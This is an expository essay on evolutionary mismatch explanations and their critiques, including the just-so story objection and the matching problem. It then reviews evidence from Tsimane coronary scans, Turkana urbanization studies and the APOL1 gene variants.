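# Critiques of evolutionary mismatch explanations and adaptive reinterpretations of modern behavior

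## What an evolutionary mismatch explanation claims

An evolutionary mismatch explanation traces a present harm to a trait that evolved under one set of conditions and now operates under another. A familiar example is the human taste for sugar. When food was scarce, sweetness marked foods rich in calories, such as ripe fruit, and people who ate them on sight did better than people who left them for later. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe this taste as a rule to eat sweet food immediately. Companies now mass-produce sugary food, and following the same rule leads to metabolic and heart disease. On this account, the harm arises because the environment changed faster than natural selection could adapt the taste, not because the taste itself is defective.

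Researchers have offered mismatch explanations for short sight, allergies, loneliness, anxiety and falling birth rates, and critics have disputed nearly every step of them. Everyday speech blurs several of the terms used in this dispute. *Fitness* is the expected genetic contribution of an individual or type to later generations. *Inclusive fitness* adds effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because one of its effects raised fitness in the past, while *adaptive behavior* raises fitness now, whatever its history. The taste for sugar can be an adaptation without being adaptive today, and fastening a seat belt may well be adaptive although people did not evolve to do it.

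*Adaptive lag* is the delay between a change in the environment and the genetic response to it. *Phenotypic plasticity*, the ability of one genotype to produce different bodies or behaviors in different conditions, can make a genetic response unnecessary because the organism adjusts within its own lifetime. Tanning is an example, but it also shows that plasticity has limits. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* that tanning suits the seasonal rise and fall of sunlight in temperate regions, but people who stay indoors for months and then step into strong sun still burn.

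The idea of evolutionary mismatch is older than the term. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, find the idea of adaptive lag in the work of the biologists who joined Darwin's theory to genetics in the mid-twentieth century. In 1958 the geneticist James Neel argued that the fat and salt in modern diets put new selection pressures on human metabolism. In 1962 he proposed a "thrifty genotype", a set of genes that suited ancestral food supplies but now leads to Type II diabetes. The psychologist John Bowlby introduced the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" (EEA) in the 1960s. Biologists now use it for the past selection pressures that shaped a given trait, though readers often take it to mean one place and time. Whether the concept is useful remains in dispute.

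The term "mismatch" dates from 1988, when Boyd Eaton, Melvin Konner and Marjorie Shostak used it in an article on chronic disease. George Williams and Randolph Nesse made it a standard term of evolutionary medicine with a 1991 article and their 1994 book *Why We Get Sick*. Psychologists adopted the term too. Norman Li, Mark van Vugt and Stephen Colarelli extended the claim from bodies to minds in their 2018 article *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis*. They argue that psychological mechanisms evolved to turn environmental inputs into useful behavior, and that many of those inputs now come in different amounts or are no longer associated with the same consequences for fitness.

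### Trait, environments and currency

In a tutorial written in 2012 and published twelve years later, Elisabeth Lloyd and colleagues define mismatch in terms of a trait (T), the ancestral environment in which it evolved (E1) and a novel environment (E2). A mismatch exists when T has a harmful effect in E2 that it did not have in E1.

The definition does not require T to have been an adaptation. Birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals. Fearlessness may have left them freer to do other things, or mutations may have accumulated because no predator removed the birds that carried them. In either case the birds die when mammalian predators arrive, and Lloyd and colleagues count both as mismatch. They therefore treat adaptive lag as a subtype of mismatch that applies only where the trait used to be useful. They exclude from mismatch traits that happen to do well in the new environment.

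Griffiths and Bourrat put the matter more generally. Anyone who asserts a mismatch has to name four things: a phenotype *P* (an observable feature of body or behavior), the actual environment $E_m$, a reference environment $E_r$, and a currency *f* in which to measure performance. Then *P* is mismatched when

$$f(P, E_m) < f(P, E_r).$$

For a claim about evolutionary history, $E_r$ is E1 and $E_m$ is E2.

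Mismatch is usually judged by its effect on fitness, but the two accounts differ on this in a way that matters for human cases. Lloyd and colleagues also count welfare, so a disease of old age with almost no effect on reproduction still qualifies. That seems reasonable, since people care about heart disease because it causes suffering and death. But evidence about health does not settle a claim about fitness, and a writer who moves from one to the other is making a different claim.

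Taken literally, the inequality compares one phenotype across two whole environments, so everything else that changed between them also affects the result. A person with a strong sweet tooth may raise more surviving children today than a forager with the same taste did, simply because fewer children die. To isolate the effect of the taste, a researcher has to hold the rest of the environment fixed or compare people with stronger and weaker versions of the taste within E2.

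### Three kinds of mismatch

Some philosophers have complained that "mismatch" is vague. Bourrat and Griffiths (2021), in *The idea of mismatch in evolutionary medicine*, answer that the word has several uses because evolutionary medicine distinguishes several forms of mismatch. Their main example is a water flea that grows defensive armor when it detects chemical traces of predators. The armor uses resources that could have gone into reproduction, so it benefits the flea only where predators live.

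Sometimes a flea detects predators' chemical traces and grows armor, but ends up in a pool without predators. This is a *simple developmental mismatch*. Nothing about the environment is new. Ponds have always varied and the chemical cue has always been unreliable, so even the best possible rule for responding to it will leave some fleas with useless armor. The reference environment is another pond, and the mismatch is measured by realized fitness, the number of offspring the individual flea actually has.

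If a pollutant imitated the predators' chemical traces in every pond, fleas everywhere would grow armor without benefit. That would be an *evolutionary developmental mismatch*, in which a plastic mechanism evolved while a cue predicted something, and the environment then changed so that the cue no longer predicted it. The mismatch is relative to the EEA and is measured by expected fitness, an average over all the animals with that mechanism. If a species of flea grew armor regardless of any cue, and its predators then died out, the result would be a *simple evolutionary mismatch*, in which a trait is fixed and the environment has changed.

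Researchers have explained diabetes both as a simple evolutionary mismatch and as an evolutionary developmental mismatch. Neel's thrifty genotype hypothesis is of the first kind. The "thrifty phenotype" hypothesis, which Nicholas Hales and David Barker published in 1992, is usually of the second. It proposes that the fetus of an ill-nourished mother develops a metabolism suited to scarcity and then grows up amid plenty. The best-known evidence comes from the seven-month famine that the German occupation imposed on the Netherlands near the end of the Second World War. People who were in the womb during the famine later developed diet-related diseases at a higher rate than people born earlier or later. Lloyd and colleagues acknowledge that hunger might simply have disrupted normal development, but they note that this explanation and the mismatch hypothesis make different predictions.

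Some individuals fit their circumstances badly even where nothing has changed for a million years, like the flea in the empty pool. Finding such individuals among humans is therefore not, by itself, evidence of adaptive lag.

### Insects and solar panels

Most of these distinctions are easier to see in aquatic insects, a case where researchers could establish each part of the explanation. Many of these insects find water by polarized light, whose waves vibrate mainly in one plane. Sunlight vibrates in all directions, but much of the light reflected by a flat water surface is horizontally polarized. According to *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, shallow water is the main natural source of polarized light. Solar panels polarize light the same way, so insects fly to them and lay eggs there, and the eggs die.

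In 2010, Gábor Horváth and colleagues measured how solar panels and water reflect and polarize light, then gave several species of aquatic insect a choice between surfaces. As Lloyd and colleagues describe the results, the insects preferred the panels to water and laid their eggs on them. Adding white, non-polarizing borders to the panels made them 10 to 26 times less attractive. The insects had apparently evolved to look for large unbroken surfaces, so they were less likely to mistake the divided panels for water.

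Panels that attract insects more than water does are a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that exaggerates a natural cue and so draws a stronger response than the natural object. Yong and colleagues give the example of male jewel beetles that try to mate with beer bottles rather than females, because the bottles exceed the females in color, gloss and size.

In this case T is attraction to polarizing surfaces, E1 is bodies of water, and E2 is a landscape with artificial polarizing surfaces in it. E1 still exists, so nobody has to reconstruct it. The borders are the strongest evidence in the argument, because they changed one feature of E2 and most of the attraction went away. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* adds further support, reporting that horseflies and one species of mayfly almost ignored panel covers that copied the fine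 texture of rose petals.

There is less evidence about the size of the harm. According to a summary on the Czech environmental site Enviweb, Horváth's group studied how attractive the panels are to insects, not how they affect reproduction. Eggs laid on glass are clearly lost, but the choice experiments don't measure how much insect populations lose overall.

### The human argument in five premises

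Explanations of human problems usually start from the other end. Somebody notices a harm and works backward to a trait and a past. Written out with sugar as the example, the argument needs five premises:

1. The trait evolved in E1. A liking for sweetness spread among people for whom sweet food was scarce and nourishing.
2. E2 differs from E1 in a respect that matters to the trait. Sugar is now cheap, concentrated and available all year.
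3. The trait does worse in E2, in fitness or in health. People who follow the taste get sick.
4. The difference between E1 and E2 causes the harm. Infection, ordinary aging or some side effect that the trait always had would be a different explanation.
5. Neither genes nor culture has yet made up for the difference.

If any one of these premises fails, the explanation fails, though the others may still hold. Premise 1 can also be harder to state than it looks. Lloyd and colleagues observe that eyes developed outdoors, over a wide range of focal distances, for as long as there have been vertebrates, and that children who spend their days indoors now develop eyes that need glasses. The indoor environment helped produce short-sightedness, so short-sightedness is not the old trait. T has to be the way eyes respond to the distances they focus on during growth, which is old.

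Popular accounts tend to leave out premise 5. Lloyd and colleagues show how much the outcome can vary. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward light, which used to lead them to the sea, but the lights of beach houses now lead them inland to die. Selection against the habit is very strong, but the turtles may go extinct before it disappears. Dark-skinned people who move to temperate regions make too little vitamin D, and a dietary supplement solves the problem without genetic change. RuBisCO, the enzyme that fixes most of the carbon in living things, evolved before the atmosphere contained much oxygen and still reacts badly with it. Organisms evolved other traits that shield the enzyme, which itself stayed the same.

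The main objections to mismatch explanations concern different premises, which is one reason the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments. Critics who call these explanations just-so stories, meaning plausible tales without independent evidence, dispute premises 1 and 4. Those who deny that there was a single ancestral environment doubt that anyone can specify E1. So do those who distrust living foragers as a guide to the past, since foragers supply much of the evidence for premises 1 and 3. If humans evolved in an unstable climate, they may have evolved to cope with change, in which case novelty alone (premise 2) predicts little. Premise 2 also fails wherever the supposedly new thing is old, as some researchers argue about drugs. Behavioral ecologists, who study how behavior serves reproduction under present conditions, dispute premise 3 and argue that much modern behavior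 is adaptive where it occurs. Low fertility is the hardest test of that view. Critics who stress that people and their cultures remake the environments they live in dispute premise 5.

### Two current versions

Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, argue that industrialization may have changed the human habitat faster than humans can adapt, enough to lower evolutionary fitness. They propose that industrial surroundings harm people both by exposing them to challenges to which they are not yet well adapted, such as air pollution and noise, and by lacking features of the natural world that people need for good health. Their review collects studies that link city life to chronic stress and to weaker reproductive, immune, cognitive and physical function.

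Stress is the paper's best example because the trait is easy to name: the stress response, which evolved for brief emergencies. In AlphaGalileo's *Humans Are Evolved for Nature, Not Cities*, a press release for the paper, Longman says that the body now responds to traffic noise or a difficult talk with the boss "as though all these stressors were lions", with no recovery in between. Air pollution is a weaker example. Lungs evolved in cleaner air, and soot damages them, but calling the damage a mismatch adds little to calling it poisoning.

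The review also switches between measures. Its evidence concerns functions that Longman and Shaw take to underpin fitness, and much of the experimental evidence is short-term. City walkers did worse than forest walkers on tests of attention and memory after walks of 50 to 55 minutes, and a Japanese project found differences in stress after 15 minutes. Such results are far from showing a difference in numbers of descendants. Longman and Shaw ask for experiments that last days instead of minutes, and they present the mismatch as a hypothesis. In the press release, Shaw is bolder about premise 5 and says that longer-term genetic adaptation takes tens to hundreds of thousands of years. Some adaptation has been much faster, such as adults' ability to digest milk, which evolved at least twice, in Europe and in Africa, within the few thousand years since people began keeping dairy animals.

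Yong and colleagues apply the idea more broadly. They attribute problems from allergies to very low fertility to mismatch, and argue that a "polycrisis" of interacting economic, technological and political shocks is making it worse. Their own hypothesis is that large populations, fragmented communities, inequality and constant exposure to other people's inflated signs of status increase both real and perceived competition, and that people respond with obsessive status-seeking, hostility or withdrawal. The paper is a conceptual review, so they present this as a hypothesis to test.

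Yong and colleagues also warn against treating every strain as a mismatch, because a working mind produces anxiety under threat and stress in competition, and did so in ancestral conditions too. A mismatch requires conditions that differ from those under which the adaptation evolved. Rivalry over status is surely ancient, so they still need evidence for their own hypothesis that today's amount of it lies outside the range that shaped human psychology. That requires knowing roughly what the range was.

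## The objection that mismatch claims are just-so stories

Critics often dismiss mismatch explanations as just-so stories. The phrase comes from Rudyard Kipling's 1902 children's book, which gives fanciful accounts of how animals got their features. In 1978 the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould applied it to evolutionary explanations that biologists accepted because they were ingenious rather than because they had passed a test.

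People who call a mismatch claim a just-so story may mean that no observation could contradict it, that some observation could but nobody has looked, or that researchers have looked and their findings fit several evolutionary stories equally well. More research can test an untested claim, but it can't help with a claim that nothing could contradict. It can separate rival stories only where they disagree about something observable.

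### Gould and Lewontin's argument

In 1979 Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin published *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, an attack on what they called the adaptationist programme. They did not deny natural selection. They objected to the way biologists used it to explain particular traits, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Biologists divide an organism into separate traits and propose a function for each. But organisms grow as wholes, and some "traits" are not separate things. The human chin, for example, results from the interaction of two regions of growth in the jaw.
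2. Some features are by-products. The domes of St Mark's Basilica in Venice rest on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space, a spandrel. Artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces exist for the mosaics. In the same way, a trait may be useful now without having spread because of that use.
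3. Selection is not the only cause of evolutionary change. Chance can make a genetic variant common, and a change in one part of the body can bring changes in other parts with it.
4. When one adaptive story fails, biologists tend to propose another, and rarely ask whether the trait is an adaptation at all.
5. There is no limit to the supply of such stories, so the fact that a story is consistent with natural selection is very weak evidence for it.

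Gould and Lewontin illustrated the fourth step with bluebirds. David Barash placed a model of a male near the nests of mountain bluebirds. Before the eggs were laid, the resident male attacked both the model and his own mate, but he was much less aggressive afterwards. Barash inferred that males guard against raising another male's young, a risk that ends with egg-laying. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that each male had met the same model several times and may simply have learned that it was harmless. Barash could have checked this by showing some males the model for the first time after laying. Other researchers then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, and the males never attacked their mates. The researchers kept Barash's explanation and suggested that replacement females are scarce for eastern bluebirds and plentiful for mountain bluebirds, which would make both results adaptive.

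Barash's claim was falsifiable because it made a prediction, which eastern bluebirds contradicted. Researchers kept the claim only by adjusting the story afterward.

Mismatch is a ready-made adjustment of this sort. If a supposed adaptation does not raise fitness today, its defender can say that the environment has changed, and then no measurement of present fitness counts against the claim. That reply is fair only if the defender can say what changed and show that the trait does better where the change has not happened.

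Lloyd and colleagues answer that "just-so story" is only another term for an untested hypothesis, and that all hypotheses start out untested. They see no reason to think evolutionary hypotheses are harder to test than others, and they consider it an advantage that evolutionary theory produces them easily. For atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, each rival to a mismatch explanation, such as infection or aging, suggests its own line of research.

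This answers the complaint that a claim is untested well, but it answers Gould and Lewontin less well, because they objected to biologists accepting stories before testing them and saw the endless supply of hypotheses as part of the trouble. Lloyd and colleagues have a better answer to the objection about by-products. They do not require a mismatched trait to have been an adaptation, so showing that it began as a by-product, or spandrel, does not refute the claim.

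### The matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith went further in a 2020 article, *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* Evolutionary psychologists explain present behavior by mental mechanisms that selection shaped in our ancestors. Smith argues that they cannot match the present mechanism to the ancestral one, and that without a match the explanation has no support. Maung (2024), in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, sets out her conditions. Researchers must show:

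- *concordance*: some ancestral trait had the same sort of effect as the present one;
- *strong vertical homology*: the present trait descends from the ancestral one by genetic inheritance and does not merely resemble it;
- *an ultimate explanation*: selection favored the ancestral trait because of that effect.

Biologists can meet all of these conditions for the vertebrate heart. Fossils show that ancient vertebrates had similar hearts, their living descendants share the contracting mechanism, and engineering-style models show why certain hearts pump blood more efficiently.

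There is much less evidence about ancient minds. Thoughts leave no clear physical trace, and casts of ancient skulls show only the outer surface of the brain. Comparisons with living apes are of limited help because humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, and social behavior varies widely among apes, even between communities of one species. Models of past fitness need details about the ancestral environment that may be unobtainable, which is also a problem for any attempt to describe E1. Maung warns that researchers tend to assume that ancient minds worked like modern ones and then use those assumed ancient minds to explain modern ones. The philosopher Jan Sleutels calls this "the Flintstones fallacy".

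Smith's most useful example is the visual word form area, a region of the cortex that specializes in reading. Writing is less than six thousand years old. Selection can change a trait in that time, as it did with milk digestion, but for most of that period very few people could read. The region therefore almost certainly develops because people learn to read, not because selection built it for reading. A researcher who found the region in every adult and knew nothing of the history of writing might easily mistake it for an adaptation.

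The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne replied to Smith on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020). He argues that Smith demands proof that is impossible "for all traits in all creatures", whereas biologists infer the best available explanation from comparisons between species and from predictions that hold up. By her standard, he suggests, no family tree of species would be reliable without a complete set of fossils. He also relays a point from Edward Hagen, another of Smith's critics, that Smith accepts that the eye-blink reflex evolved by natural selection, even though the evidence for this is the same kind she rejects in evolutionary psychology. Coyne still thinks that a lot of evolutionary psychology is untestable storytelling, often with samples that are too small.

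"All traits" is too strong, since the heart meets the standard. But Coyne is right that biologists often establish descent without fossils. The enzyme RuBisCO occurs in all three main branches of life, so it probably evolved before they separated, and Lloyd and colleagues accept that inference. They also accept that aquatic insects' attraction to polarized light is an adaptation, even without fossil evidence of the behavior or knowledge of its genetics, because the trait is complex and reproduction depends on it. Many human mental traits are not shared by a wide range of related species and have no obvious function. The matching problem is therefore serious for some traits and mild for others.

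### Snakes and depression

Fear of snakes is one of the milder cases, and the best evidence comes from monkeys. In experiments published in 1989 and 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka took laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that did not fear snakes and showed them videotapes of other monkeys reacting with fear. Monkeys that saw the fear directed at toy snakes or a toy crocodile became afraid of those objects, but monkeys that saw the same reactions apparently directed at artificial flowers or a toy rabbit did not. So the monkeys were not born afraid of snakes, but they learned to fear them much more readily than flowers.

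This evidence partly meets Smith's conditions. Another primate has a similar readiness to learn the fear, common descent would explain the similarity, and the benefit of avoiding venomous snakes is clear. But the evidence does not show that the same brain mechanism operates in both species, and the crocodile result suggests that the readiness extends beyond snakes. If there is an adaptation, it is the readiness to learn the fear rather than the fear itself.

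There is a good case that fear of snakes is an adaptation, but that doesn't make it a mismatch, because the case that it causes harm in the modern environment (E2) is weak. Popular accounts contrast snakes with cars, which kill far more city-dwellers and frighten them less. But an unnecessary fear of snakes does most city-dwellers little harm, and the road deaths would come from too little fear of cars.

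Researchers agree that depression is harmful, by contrast, but disagree about the evolved trait behind it. Maung divides the evolutionary hypotheses into three groups. On a *breakdown* hypothesis, such as Jerome Wakefield's, selection shaped mechanisms for regulating sadness and responses to loss, and depression occurs when they fail. On a *persistence* hypothesis, depression was useful and sometimes still is. Steven Hollon and colleagues propose that it keeps people's attention on a difficult problem until they solve it.

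According to mismatch hypotheses, depression is a response that used to be useful. John Price and colleagues suggest that, in small hierarchical groups, it kept people from fighting dominant members. Randolph Nesse suggests that low mood stopped people from putting more effort into a failing project, such as a poor foraging trip, and from rushing into a risky alternative. He adds that modern projects "tend to be huge, vulnerable, and irreplaceable", so the same response may no longer help.

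Choosing between these hypotheses requires knowing what the ancestral mechanism did when it worked properly. On Wakefield's account it prevented depression, whereas on Price's, Nesse's or Hollon's it produced depression. Present-day data don't settle this. In 2016 Nicholas Jacobson compared psychiatric diagnoses with fertility in a national sample and found that some diagnoses were associated with higher fertility and others with lower. Even a clear result would show only whether a condition is adaptive now, in one society. Such data also don't rule out that depression is a by-product of a general capacity for learning, or something new that arises when people develop in modern conditions.

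Maung concludes that many of these hypotheses are untestable. His argument better supports the weaker conclusion that the evidence fits too many of them. He accepts that researchers can test, to some extent, whether a trait raises fitness in a given environment. A consistent finding of lower fitness would count against persistence in that environment, but it would be compatible with both breakdown and mismatch.

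Maung leans toward the developmental explanation, and he cites higher rates of depression in cities as evidence that modern conditions affect the mind. A mismatch hypothesis also predicts higher rates, so the finding favors neither explanation. The two may also be compatible. Maung's definition of mismatch requires something that was adaptive for our ancestors, but under Lloyd and colleagues' looser definition, a mind that develops badly in modern surroundings could also count. The looser claim is easier to defend, but it does not explain why depression takes the form it does.

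### Hypotheses that researchers gave up

The charge that evolutionary hypotheses cannot be falsified even in principle has the clearest answer. In *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (2026), Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, a group around the evolutionary psychologist David Buss, describe three tested hypotheses that they regard as refuted. They call a hypothesis falsifiable if it entails concrete predictions that obtainable evidence could contradict. They reserve *falsification* for evidence that directly contradicts a prediction, and use *refutation* more broadly, for cases where the evidence as a whole has undermined the hypothesis.

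According to the dual-mating hypothesis, women seek good genes outside their long-term relationship when they are fertile, so their preferences should shift toward masculine men at ovulation. Early studies found this shift, but later ones with better methods mostly did not, including a study of 584 women that tracked ovulation with hormone measurements. In 2023 some of the hypothesis's originators conceded that the early claims "were likely too bold".

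According to the mate deprivation hypothesis, men have an evolved tendency to resort to rape when they lack consensual partners. In several studies, men who reported more consensual partners also reported more coercion, the opposite of the prediction.

The biologist Edward Wilson suggested the third hypothesis, that genes linked to male homosexuality could persist if gay men helped their relatives raise more children. Nieces and nephews share half as many genes with a man as his own children do, so his help would have to add at least four of them for every two children he did not have. Costello and colleagues know of no evidence for an effect near that size.

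These cases show that claims about psychological adaptations can fail, and that researchers sometimes abandon them. The dual-mating case is the most persuasive, because some of the people who backed away from the idea had a stake in it. The authors also answer Smith by arguing that a hypothesis about the distant past can have consequences in the present, just as a theory of the early universe predicts what astronomers should see today.

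Costello and colleagues are less reassuring about the habit that Gould and Lewontin described. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, they hold that researchers may revise lower-level assumptions after a failed prediction and keep the broader theory. Buss and a colleague, for example, once predicted that spreading rumors of a rival's promiscuity would work in every mating context. They later proposed that it works for women competing for long-term partners but can backfire when men want a short-term partner. Such a revision is progress, rather than another bluebird story, if it makes a new prediction that could also fail. This one does, because it limits where the tactic should work. Costello and colleagues admit that the field relies too much on verbal hypotheses and would do better with mathematical models, which force researchers to state their assumptions.

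None of the three abandoned hypotheses is a mismatch claim. Each is about whether a mechanism exists in people today, or works as its proponents said, so rejecting it doesn't show how researchers would test a comparison between E1 and E2.

The third case shows how someone could use mismatch to defend a failing hypothesis. Some studies in Samoa found that fa'afafine, males who live in a feminine gender role and are attracted to men, gave more help to nieces and nephews than other men did. Studies in Canada, Japan, Spain, the United States and Britain found no such difference among gay men. A defender could reply that modern industrial life suppresses the tendency. Costello and colleagues consider whether rejection by families might suppress it, but they do not accept this as a defense of the hypothesis. The requirement of four extra nieces and nephews also applies in Samoa, and nobody has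 shown that fa'afafine meet it.

### The evidence a mismatch claim needs

If a just-so story is an untested hypothesis, somebody has to say what a test would involve. Lloyd and colleagues list the evidence that a well-supported mismatch claim would include:

- which population is evolving;
- which trait is at issue, in terms a researcher can measure;
- how people inherit the trait;
- that the trait existed in E1, and what it did for fitness there;
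- the mechanism that linked it to fitness in E1, if the claim is that it was an adaptation;
- the harm that goes with it in E2;
- the mechanism that produces that harm.

Several of these items are harder to establish than they look. For atherosclerosis, the relevant population might be the people who spread out of Africa some 60,000 years ago or the inhabitants of one region who have eaten a particular diet for 3,000 years. A trait that shows no inherited variation today may still have evolved by selection, because strong selection removes such variation. Lloyd and colleagues do not expect a researcher to begin with the full set. A suggestive case needs a population, a trait, some evidence of harm now and some evidence that the trait existed in E1 and was useful or neutral there. Confirmation is a matter of degree, and each further item strengthens the claim.

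Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, use a shorter test for diseases:

1. The condition is more common or more severe in the novel environment than in the ancestral one.
2. Some environmental variable that differs between the two accounts for the condition.
3. A molecular or physiological mechanism explains how the change in the environment produces it.

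Researchers can't examine our ancestors directly, so Lea and colleagues compare industrial societies with subsistence populations, groups that get most of their food by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. They warn that these groups are not ancestral populations and that differences in sanitation, medical care and age structure can distort the comparison. Researchers have had the most success meeting the first two criteria, especially for heart disease.

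The third requirement is the hardest to meet. At the genetic level, it calls for a variant that shows signs of past selection and is linked to better health in the ancestral environment and worse health in the new one. Lea and colleagues find only a handful of clear cases. In one, variants of the gene *APOL1* protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, which is why the variants are common in Africa. They are also common among African Americans and raise their risk of kidney disease.

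In its physiological form, the third criterion does not require evidence about past selection. A lung disease caused by factory dust could therefore meet all three criteria, since it is more common where there are factories, dust accounts for it, and doctors can explain how dust scars the lungs. Most people would call that an injury rather than a mismatch. Lloyd and colleagues' list does more to separate injuries from mismatches because it also requires an account of what the trait did in E1.

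Nesse's proposal about depression is a useful test case for Lea and colleagues' criteria because a popular version of it is easy to believe. In that version, modern life traps us in careers and commitments we can't leave, and a mood that evolved to make us drop bad projects turns into illness. Higher rates of depression in cities give the proposal some support on the first criterion, but comparing cities with the countryside is not the same as comparing industrial societies with subsistence populations.

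Comparing cities with the countryside does not test Nesse's explanation, because city living does not measure the variable Nesse names, which is how large and how hard to replace people's projects are. Cities also differ from the countryside in noise, crowding, poverty and distance from family. To isolate Nesse's variable, a researcher would have to compare people whose work or relationship is failing and see whether those without good alternatives stay depressed longer than those with them, when their other circumstances are similar. Even a positive result would not show that the same mood once helped foragers.

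## Mismatch claims put to the test: heart disease, obesity and sleep

Researchers have come closest to meeting Lea and colleagues' criteria in studies of heart disease. Obesity and sleep are harder cases, and the best-known mismatch claim about each has done badly when tested.

### Coronary arteries in the Bolivian Amazon

The Tsimane are about 16,000 people who hunt, gather, fish and farm along a tributary of the Amazon. Kaplan, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Coronary atherosclerosis in indigenous South American Tsimane*, report CT scans of 705 Tsimane aged 40 to 94. The scans measured calcium that had hardened in fatty deposits in the heart's arteries. The researchers treated a score above 100 as a sign of significant disease. They found no calcium in 596 people (85 percent) and a score above 100 in only 20 (3 percent).

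Researchers compared the coronary calcium scores of the Tsimane with those of 6,814 Americans in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis. Among people over 75, 8 percent of the Tsimane had scores of 100 or more, compared with about half of the Americans. Calcium appeared 24 years later in the Tsimane than in the Americans, and Tsimane scores reached 100 about 28 years later.

The gap between the Tsimane and industrial populations is probably real. Only two people refused to take part, and most of the studies used for comparison left out people who already had heart disease, which makes industrial populations look healthier than they are. When the researchers asked families about 50 recent adult deaths, only one sounded like a heart attack, so it seems unlikely that many Tsimane with bad arteries die before they can be scanned. The scans can't detect deposits that have not yet calcified,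 so they may miss some early disease.

Lloyd and colleagues named infection and aging as rivals to a mismatch explanation of atherosclerosis, and the Tsimane data count against both. Half of the participants had high levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and more than two-thirds of Tsimane adults have intestinal worms at any given time. If chronic infection alone clogged arteries, theirs should be clogged. Aging alone can't be the cause either, since 65 percent of those over 75 had no coronary calcium. Kaplan and colleagues leave open the possibility that infection does damage in combination with high cholesterol.

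But some members of the team had earlier scanned mummies and found that atherosclerosis, or hardening of the arteries, was common in several ancient populations. The evidence therefore supports the claim that industrial conditions bring heart disease on decades earlier and in far more people, but not the stronger, popular claim that our ancestors had none.

What protects the Tsimane is less certain. They have low levels of LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries, and they smoke little and eat little saturated fat. Men are physically active for six to seven hours a day and women for four to six. Because these factors occur together, a survey of one population cannot separate their effects. The cardiologist Amitava Banerjee, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, called the work a high-quality observational study, and a study of that kind can rarely establish cause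 on its own. Inherited protection is unlikely, though. Average LDL rose steadily after 2011, when small gasoline motors made it easier to travel to the market town by river, and genes do not change that fast.

### Herders who moved to town

Comparing the Tsimane with Americans mixes differences in lifestyle with differences in ancestry. *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health* (Lea, Martins and colleagues, 2020) largely avoids this problem by comparing Turkana who live in different ways. The Turkana are traditionally nomadic herders in the desert of northwest Kenya, where milk supplies about 62 percent of their calories. Some have given up herding but stayed in the region, and others have moved to towns in central Kenya.

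The researchers examined 1,226 adults in 44 places. They measured ten indicators, including blood pressure, body mass index (BMI), cholesterol and blood glucose, though they had cholesterol and glucose readings for only about a third of the sample. For each person they also calculated the share of indicators that were past the clinical cutoff for disease:

| Group | Average share of indicators past the cutoff |
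|---|---|
| Herders | 4.0% |
| Rural Turkana who no longer herd | 6.8% |
| Urban Turkana | 13.4% |
| US adults | 38.8% |

No herder was obese, and herders did not differ on any single health indicator from rural people who had given up herding, even though the latter ate far more cooking oil, salt and sugar. The urban group had higher BMI, blood pressure, triglycerides and blood glucose. The researchers infer that there is a threshold, and that people can start eating some market foods without much harm as long as they live somewhere remote and do physically demanding work.

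Urban Turkana were still much leaner than Americans. Their LDL cholesterol was also as low as the herders', which fits poorly with the view that modern life damages the heart by raising LDL. People also choose whether to move, so some of the difference between urban and rural Turkana may have existed before the move.

The Turkana results also count against developmental mismatch, the idea that a body prepared for scarcity early in life does badly amid plenty. On that hypothesis, moving from a rural birthplace to a city should be especially harmful, but the researchers found no such effect. People born in densely populated places had poorer adult health whether they lived in town or country as adults, so lifelong city-dwellers were at the highest risk. This does not refute the findings from the Dutch famine, since an ordinary rural childhood is not a famine, but it makes developmental mismatch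 a poor general explanation of disease in people who move to cities.

Lea and colleagues also tried to identify which features of town life cause the harm. They estimated the effect of urban living on each indicator, added a possible cause to the model, and checked how far the urban effect shrank. Market foods explained part of the difference in BMI and waist size but not in blood pressure. Population density and dependence on the market for work usually explained more. Population density doesn't directly raise blood pressure, so it must stand in for something else, such as total calories, exertion or stress.

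Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026), in *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, found the same pattern in about 3,700 Turkana and 1,119 Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia. In both groups, local infrastructure and household possessions predicted health better than diet did. The researchers suspect that these measures reflect physical activity, wider access to market goods and how long people have lived with a market economy. *The effects of lifestyle change on indicators of cardiometabolic health*, a study of 225 Daasanach, another herding people of East Africa, adds some support, since blood pressure was higher nearer to markets. Researchers have therefore shown that something about town life raises the risk, but not what it is.

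The "ancestral" way of life in the Turkana case is herding, which began only within the last several thousand years. Lea and colleagues point out that present-day foragers have no better heart and metabolic health than herders or small-scale farmers. A milk-based diet would have been unfamiliar to people 100,000 years ago, yet the herders are healthy. This weakens the popular idea that people need to eat as their ancestors did in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago.

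### Three genes

The *APOL1* variants that protect against sleeping sickness but raise the risk of kidney disease are the standard example of genetic mismatch. In 2024 Rasheed Gbadegesin and colleagues reported that these variants also raise the risk of kidney disease in Ghana and Nigeria. The harm is therefore not limited to American conditions, but African Americans have lost the benefit. Under Griffiths and Bourrat's inequality this is still a mismatch, because the variants do worse where there is no sleeping sickness. Under Lloyd and colleagues' definition, which requires a harm that was absent in the ancestral environment, it may not be.

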